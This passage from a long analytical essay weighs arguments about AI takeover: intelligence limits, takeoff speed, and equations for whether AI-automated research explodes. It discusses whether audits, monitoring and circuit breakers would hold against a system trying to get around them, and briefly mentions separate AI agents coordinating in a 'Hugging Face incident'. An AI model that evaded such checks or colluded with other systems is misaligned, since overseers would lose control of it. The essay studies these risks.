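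Chollet also argues that no single mind could design an AI. He says civilisation does it, using books, computers and billions of brains over many generations, so no single AI will design a better one either. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess match in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the leadership of four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks human brains combine badly because speech connects them so slowly. The example is a good one for problems that, like chess, can be solved by thinking alone, but much of what civilisation contributes to AI is physical.

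Even a very general learner needs some experience with a particular problem before it becomes good at it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and objects only that "some experience" could mean three days as easily as three decades. AlphaGo Zero needed three days to become good at Go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example closer to three decades. Self-driving cars improved through much the same loop as game-playing programs, in which better performance produces better data, which improves performance again. But the process took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could widen their tests only slowly. A takeover would include many tasks like this. A better learner would need fewer miles on the road, but Chollet has since argued that no learner can be much better than humans.

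### Whether people already learn almost as well as possible

In a March 2026 post, Chollet argued that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how efficiently a learner turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is close to a sphere. He thinks human intelligence is already fairly close to the bound, and he doesn't count speed, memory or recall as part of intelligence. Towell quotes and disputes the post in a blog essay, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

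Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of ideal prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length, and combines the programs' predictions according to those weights. Given enough data, it would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. No real computer could carry it out, so it serves only as an upper limit on prediction.

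Kelly had argued more crudely in 2017 that nothing else in physics is infinite, so reason shouldn't be either, and asked why the limit could not be us. A finite limit is no reassurance if it is far above human intelligence. As Yudkowsky puts it, a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. Chollet's version is better because it gives a reason to think the limit is near, but it is hard to reconcile with his older essay. If there is no general intelligence, as that essay argued, there is no general optimum to be close to. To say that a learner is near the optimum, as a ball can be nearly round, Chollet has to judge learners by how they do in worlds like ours, which is what Yudkowsky did in answering him.

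The coins help show what Chollet's claim depends on. Laplace's rule is almost perfect for a coin that is merely biased. Someone who knew the bias in advance would predict better for the first few flips, but hardly any better after a couple of hundred. If the coin follows a cycle, however, the rule keeps predicting poorly no matter how many flips it gets. People could likewise be close to perfect on the patterns that human brains can represent and unable to detect others.

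Towell thinks there are many others. He puts conscious working memory at about seven items, and argues that a notebook lets people store more items but not consider more of them together. If eight coins are rigged so that the number of heads is always even, any seven of them look perfectly random, yet those seven determine the eighth. A mind that could compare only seven coins at a time would not find the pattern. Towell's real example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence each other at once. Scientists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before the AI system AlphaFold solved it.

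Chollet's defence is that people can get most of a machine's advantages by using external tools. AlphaFold fits this defence about as well as it fits Towell's attack, since people built it and use its predictions. The defence fails once a tool can act on its own, because the human is no longer part of the system whose abilities are in question. The forklift essay has the same problem, because its author admitted that the driver might also be an AI.

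Nobody has measured how close human intelligence is to its upper limit. Towell cites a human score of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from very few examples, and adds that AI systems score much lower. That comparison is out of date, because leading AI systems, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have reached or passed that human score on the first version of the test. But neither the old scores nor the new ones can show how close humans are to the limit. If intelligence is the ratio of skill gained to experience used, measuring it requires knowing both, and language models have read far more than any person could.

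Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a ball that can only get so round offers limited reassurance. By his own measure, today's systems probably convert experience into skill much less efficiently than people do. They have still solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, because they used huge amounts of data and computation.

If humans reached, say, 90 per cent of the best possible ratio, a perfect learner would get only about 11 per cent more out of the same experience (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). But a system with exactly our ratio that ran as a thousand copies and pooled what they learned would have a thousand times the experience. Many of the lessons would overlap, so its skill wouldn't be a thousand times greater, but none of its advantage would depend on a better ratio. The system would be just as hard to beat if Chollet chose not to call this advantage intelligence.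 Even if his argument is right, it limits only one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, the qualitatively better mind, and doesn't limit the fast mind or the large group of minds.

### Power from tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Levy, they attribute human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains, and they count AI as another of these tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

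Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute Yudkowsky's inference from capability to power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they rely on giving it harmless aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in limiting its power through audits, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program access only to what its task requires.

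These are sensible precautions against ordinary accidents. Whether they would hold against a system trying to get around them depends on how much more capable it was than its guards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to be small, partly because they think irreducible error leaves little room to forecast better than trained people.

Other writers also argue that thinking is only one input. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations help to identify promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only because they leave some of it out, and someone still has to check them against reality. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers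 who treat artificial general intelligence as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from earlier technologies. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity barely showed in the productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. The benefits of computers and the internet also took decades to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, even if its methods improve very quickly. A study they cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

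That survey is more than two years old and describes much weaker systems than today's. The comparison with electricity is still a good argument that AI will transform the economy slowly. It is much less convincing about takeover, because Narayanan and Kapoor define power in a way that includes what a farmer gains from a new tractor. Takeover depends on the ability to act against the wishes of others, which can grow without anyone redesigning a factory.

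Narayanan and Kapoor have more or less conceded this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their essay's economics but not its view of the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two parts rest on different arguments. Slow adoption explains why jobs will not disappear suddenly, but somebody who wants to do harm with AI can skip that process. They recommend resilience against such people, meaning many defences spread across society. They were writing about human attackers, but an AI system with aims of its own could skip the process too.

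Some critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 Substack essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer continuity with the past from gradual impact, and normality from continuity. The criticism is fair, since a gradual change can still have an unprecedented result. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. If that still counts as normal technology, people can give a normal technology a great deal of power.

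Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant "mundane", and that even electricity counts as normal in their sense. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they allow that their view may look almost tautological, but say it is worth stating because it contrasts with the belief in superintelligence. But then calling AI normal can't be a reason to reject that belief. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Electricity is evidence about speed, but it is little evidence about where a technology that can do intellectual work ends up.

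Narayanan still supports the framework, but he has become more explicit about what could invalidate it. The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff and treated recursive self-improvement as a possibility that would have little effect on the pace of AI's impact. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He added that he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

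In September 2026 Narayanan responded to figures from Anthropic on how much of its research AI now does. He predicted that even if AI could do every task that people can specify, people would still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He wrote that a closed loop in which AI improved itself without people could end that control, and would be a better target for regulation than computing power thresholds. He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory.

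## The case for large but gradual change

Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano expect AI to change the world far more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Hanson thinks that machines will eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the economy may then grow much faster. He has granted that a single machine vastly smarter than any million people would be a problem, which nearly concedes the fourth premise, that a large enough lead in intelligence gives control. But he and Christiano doubt that one system will leap that far ahead of everyone else.

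### Hanson's case against a lone winner

Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" means an AI's sudden growth through improving itself. The two disputed a scenario Yudkowsky calls "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds an AI that can rewrite its own code, and the AI outgrows the rest of the world.

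Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He said such loops of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world's growth rate. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have traveled through time to see modern software, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large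 community of builders and users.

If AI is like this, a project that hides its discoveries and works alone will fall behind. Hanson compared such a project to a better-planned New York in the desert. Few people would move there, because most of a city's value comes from the people already in it and the particular things they do. He thought that minds, too, owe most of their power to their content (their knowledge, routines and strategies) and less to their architecture, or overall design.

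Hanson also compared how much the first movers gained in earlier transitions. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new territory and half through locals copying and interbreeding with them. The birthplaces of industry gained only a modest advantage, because they needed trading partners and others could copy them. Hanson attributed the decline mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky rejected farming and industry as comparisons and preferred the origins of life and of human minds. There are too few cases to settle which comparison is right.

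Yudkowsky's main reply was that architecture matters more than Hanson thought. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights, and certainly not a thousand. He also thought that AIs of different designs could hardly trade what they learned, because each would encode even its concept of an apple in its own way.

Language models have developed in ways neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models come close to that description. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, but language models need far more. Developers have also got around the private languages of different systems by training one model on the output of a stronger one. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from the newsletter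 Interconnects, credits this method, called distillation, with some of the field's rapid gains. Distillation favours Hanson's view because it lets knowledge pass between systems, at least once a developer gives outsiders access to its model.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their rhetoric suggests. Hanson understood the basement scenario to require growth by a factor of about 10²⁰ in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that he imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then a further hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI could build nanotechnology. He said his argument would also work with a two-year explosion, because a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁷ steps in that time. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years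 was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Leading AI systems now need data centres that would not fit in a basement, but a company can still conceal what runs inside them. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it.

Yudkowsky's description of three technological landscapes may be the most useful part of the debate. If progress is smooth, nobody can get far ahead, even if nobody shares their discoveries. If it is steep, a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If there are cliffs, somebody eventually makes a discovery that gives them the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks AI has cliffs.

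Hanson has continued to doubt it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of his reasons, including that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware. Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that the sources behind these assertions are weaker than Hanson makes them sound. According to notes published by AI Impacts, Hanson has said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence. Yudkowsky has since suggested the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It is a good example, but it didn't give anyone a lasting lead, because its inventors at Google published it and their rivals adopted it.

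In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the probability of a sudden takeover by one self-improving system at much less than one per cent. He reasoned partly that very large single advances, advances that improve many abilities at once, and powerful techniques that stay secret for long are each rare, so an advance with all three features must be rarer still. How much rarer depends on whether the features tend to occur together. If one advance in ten had each feature, the share with all three would be one in a thousand if the features were unrelated, and one in ten if they always occurred together. They might well be related in AI research, because a company that found a much better way to automate research would improve many abilities at once and would have a strong reason to keep the method secret.

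### Christiano's test

Bostrom, as summarised by AI Impacts, classifies a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

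Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI before incredibly powerful AI, and this earlier AI will already transform the economy and give its owners large military advantages. Incredibly powerful AI will then have to compete in a world full of very powerful AI.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that technical progress can be gradual and still fail this test. A reply to that post, apparently by Christiano, considers a simple case in which AI perfectly substitutes for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. The table below holds human output at 100 and compares AI output that triples every year with AI output that grows tenfold.

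| Year | AI output (tripling) | World output | AI output (tenfold growth) | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.25 | 101.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

In both cases, world output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. With tripling, it has also almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. With tenfold growth, world output has risen by only an eighth before the one-year doubling. In general, if AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) of human output. The faster AI output grows, the smaller its share of the economy just before the jump, even though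 it grows at a constant rate in both columns.

The reply raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary. Its author still expects several things to slow growth down. For example, people and AI systems complement each other, and doubling the number of researchers does not double research output. But if half of all AI labour went into AI research, AI progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

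### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expects economic growth to stay roughly on trend until the world ends, partly because regulation and bureaucracy keep new technology out of the economy. A company that designs a vaccine in a day may still wait months for permission to sell it, but a superintelligence would not need permission to act. If he is right, Christiano's test might give no warning.

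He also argued that a slightly worse design can have a much smaller effect. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human thought, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. The two reactors are almost identical, and an engineer can gradually turn one into the other.

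Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work hard to make each system useful. He gave a similar explanation for the sudden progress in Go, saying that improvement comes more easily in fields where nobody has spent much money. He expects the AI industry to have already spent trillions by the time AI can do its own research. This is a good reply, because a project can't easily surprise rivals who are looking for the same thing with comparable budgets. But it doesn't fully answer the reactor example, because rivals could all approach the same threshold together, and the one that crossed it a month early would then be growing while the others were not.

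Christiano doesn't expect research to be slow either. He suggested that after AI first doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), and the speed would rise without limit. Real research would run into some obstacle first, but the example shows that a process can accelerate out of control without any jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, makes the point with Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but dangerously steep for skiing. The post summarises a model in which Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

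### Growth through many systems

In *Science* in March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wrote that they expect intelligence to grow through many interacting agents instead of a single mind. The economist and blogger Noah Smith made a related argument in July 2026. He grants that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns, as Chollet suggests by comparing it to a ball that is already nearly round, but he still expects AI to cause something like another industrial revolution. He gives three reasons, none of which requires a machine much more intelligent than a smart person.

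Smith's first reason is that machine minds are easy to copy, so their number does not depend on the birth rate. His second concerns tacit knowledge, the tricks that workers use but cannot explain. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method for making them, because each employee knows a different part. AI could watch a factory through sensors and smart glasses, work out the tricks and suggest improvements. Smith's third reason is that machines may be able to use some regularities that are too complicated for people to grasp or explain. Human language seems to be an example, since researchers failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules and language models then mastered it. Smith speculates that economics and the behaviour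 of plasma may be others.

His argument about tacit knowledge has mixed implications for takeover. AI that helps lagging firms learn what the leaders know would reduce the leaders' advantage, as Hanson would expect. But Hanson also relies on the fact that nobody can make much alone. He has complained since 1999 that futurists imagine colonies and factories far more self-sufficient than any real ones, and Zeiss is a good example of the dependence they overlook. A system that could learn methods like Zeiss's by watching would need less cooperation from people.

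### Smooth and sudden progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is probably the best single measure of how smooth progress has been. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

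These figures fit the views of Hanson and Christiano, since progress was faster than the trend but no company pulled far ahead of its rivals. The index is limited evidence about takeover, however, because it excludes systems that developers keep private and averages over many abilities, which can hide a jump in one of them.

Hacking ability did jump in April 2026, when Anthropic released its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published that June, Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear whether the model was much better in practice at discovering them. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky, since one company briefly had an unusual advantage in an ability that would matter in a takeover. But its lead over the nearest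 competitor may have been shorter than seven months, because that competitor might also have been ahead of trend. Anthropic also used the advantage to help defenders, and in June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading AI systems scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to figures gathered by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Fable 5.2 79 per cent. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 per cent.

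A graph of these scores would show a sudden, steep rise, but there are more ordinary explanations for it. *State of play of AI progress* argues that new benchmarks tend to start near zero and then become training goals, with laboratories paying for practice data that closely resembles the test. Steady progress can also produce a sudden rise in scores on multi-step tasks. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle in about 0.6 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will solve it in about 74 per cent.

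The same arithmetic is also a reason to worry, because breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps in a row. A smooth improvement in reliability could turn a system that almost never succeeds into one that usually does. ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that small improvements can have large effects, but very little to the idea of a lone winner, since two companies had reached high scores by the same month.

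### Losing control without a sudden leap

Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover less likely mainly because it leaves the leading system with capable rivals that can watch it, patch the flaws it might exploit and help people resist it. Weaker systems will also have misbehaved earlier, in ways people can study. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve those checks.

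These protections depend on the size of the gap between developers as well as on how smoothly AI improves. At 14 index points a year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals leads by 7 points. If everyone's progress became ten times faster, which the philosopher Toby Ord thinks could happen without an intelligence explosion, the same six-month lead would be 70 points, or five years of progress at the earlier rate, even though no developer had made a sudden jump.

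People could also lose control to many systems at once. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the choices of a hostile AI with a decisive advantage, valuing trade at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000. An AI with strong rivals can't simply choose to take over, and Hanson expects most conflicts to stay within a system of peace and property. But a group of AI systems might manage together what none could manage alone, and separate agents already coordinated in this way in the Hugging Face incident. Competition among AI systems protects people only if some of those systems support people.

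Large but gradual change doesn't require a conspiracy either. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more research, people may lose the opportunity and expertise to notice and fix problems. Similarly, a government that automates its work could need the cooperation of fewer people. Even if each step is profitable and reversible when somebody takes it, the combined result might not be.

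## Whether AI research by AI outruns diminishing returns

Christiano's example of accelerating research and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion both assume that each improvement brings the next one sooner. But improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. If the difficulty rises faster than the AI systems' ability to overcome it, each improvement takes longer than the last and the explosion gradually stops.

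In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the rate at which intelligence grows is "optimization power" (the quality-weighted design effort going into a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes). Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much extra thinking a mind gets back from the thought it puts into improving itself. Both framings are sensible but hard to connect to data. Most recent work starts from an equation that economists already had for nearly the same problem.

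### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology grows. Applied to AI software, it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, measured for instance by how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

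The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easiest to see after dividing both sides by *A*. The left side is then the proportional growth rate of the software, or its pace:

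pace = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

Suppose λ is 1. If β is also 1, the pace of progress halves each time the software doubles in quality, unless the number of researchers doubles too. If β is 0.5, about 1.4 times as many researchers are enough to maintain the pace after each doubling. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the pace keeps falling. Technology has nevertheless grown fairly steadily, and Jones's explanation, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts it, was that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers. That link is slow, since people take decades to raise and train. AI researchers would be much quicker to add. If *A* measures efficiency, doubling it allows the same chips to run twice as many copies, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the fixed stock of compute. Putting this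 into the equation gives

pace = constant × *A*^λ / *A*^β = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Better software now speeds up progress by adding researchers (λ) and slows it by leaving them with harder problems (β). Progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software about four times as efficient.

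Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on *A* in d*A*/d*t* once AI supplies the labour. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ. If λ is 1, an *r* of 1.9 in this report corresponds to about 1.47 in Ord's paper.

### Fizzles and explosions

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the required work triples with each doubling of the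 workforce. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, they take 1.5 months and just over one month. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but *r* is about 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

The table below shows the same calculation for other values of *r*, with λ set to 1, so the pace scales as *A*^(1−1/*r*). Times are multiples of the first doubling time.

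| *r* | Change in pace each time *A* doubles | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.84 | 24.6 | no limit |
| 1 | × 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | × 1.12 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.9 | × 1.39 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

In the last two rows the software becomes infinitely good within a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The equation for AI software would stop working at some point, just as an equation for a growing animal population stops working when the animals run short of food. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. The time needed for one cycle of improvement probably can't shrink to nothing either. And *r* must fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips allows, because at that limit more effort produces no further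 improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this fall in its model, so progress first speeds up and then slows down.

The software's room for improvement therefore matters as much as whether *r* is above 1. With λ at 1 and *r* at 1.9, the pace of progress rises tenfold once the software is about 130 times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, the same speedup takes a millionfold improvement. If *r* is 1.2 and efficiency can rise at most a thousandfold, the pace should roughly triple and then decline.

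Even if *r* is below 1, progress may be very fast before it slows, so a "fizzle" is less reassuring than it sounds. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guess that full automation would at first cut this to a month or two, because so many AI researchers would be at work. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making the software about thirty times as efficient in under a year. At 0.8, ten doublings would take about two years, against five at the present rate. Much of the danger comes from the initial jump in speed, which doesn't depend on *r*, though Eth and Davidson admit that their estimate of the jump is guesswork.

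### Estimates of *r*

The basic way to estimate *r* is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson make a very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems has become about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States has grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

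*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, uses a more careful statistical method and covers five kinds of software. Reinforcement learning, listed in the table, trains a system by trial, error and reward. Satisfiability solvers check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints.

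| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals include values below it. Chess has the best data and is the only field with a central estimate below 1. Even for chess, the evidence that research effort causes progress is weak, because the statistics can't rule out that people put in more effort when progress is going well. Eth and Davidson give the chess estimate less weight than the one for vision because they consider chess programs less like the most advanced AI. That may be right, but the vision estimate is based on worse data.

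Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1, and it is also the most relevant because language models are the systems most likely to do the research.

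These estimates use a crude measure of effort, the research published in each field, but fields borrow ideas from each other. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique from computer vision for passing information around the layers of a network. A narrow definition of the field leaves out researchers who contributed such ideas, while a broad one includes many who contributed nothing. Leaving researchers out biases the estimate of *r* only if their number grew at a different rate from the number of researchers counted. If it grew more slowly, total effort rose less than the estimate assumes, and the true *r* is higher.

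A more worrying problem is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because more chips were available to run them. The transformer, for instance, improves large training runs much more than small ones. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

The estimates may also be too low. They mostly measure the compute needed to train a model, and leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better tool use. They also don't account for the possibility that a cleverer researcher is worth more than several average ones. Eth and Davidson think each of these omissions could make the estimates too low by up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.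 These adjustments are based more on judgement than on measurement. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the middle of their final range is 1.

It is also not obvious that *A* measures the right thing. The number of copies a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each copy, but the estimates are of the compute needed to train one. Greater training efficiency gives the company a more capable system for the same money. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour rises in proportion to this capability, which they call a potentially questionable assumption. Ord notes that a model in which only efficiency improves describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive.

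I. J. Good's argument holds only if *r* is above 1. The evidence makes this plausible but doesn't show that it is likely, at least when the chips are held fixed.

### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues base the most prominent recent case for an intelligence explosion on these estimates. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, since better chips run better tools for designing chips, but people still did much of the work in between. If AI did all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

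Chan and colleagues suggest that readers who doubt extra researchers would matter imagine AI companies with a tenth of their present researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a good reason to think that λ is well above zero, but it does not help estimate β, because it concerns the number of people working on today's problems and not how hard the next problems will be.

They list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps such as long training runs that take time however many researchers there are. They find the evidence mixed on most of these. Text on the internet, for example, is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have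 addressed this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result is faster. It suits biology much less, because the answers come from slow and noisy experiments. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are far better at AI research than at most other things.

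Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current doubling time for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then the pace is more than ten times today's, and a year of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. This result assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays constant while the software becomes about 500 times as efficient, and that nothing else slows progress.

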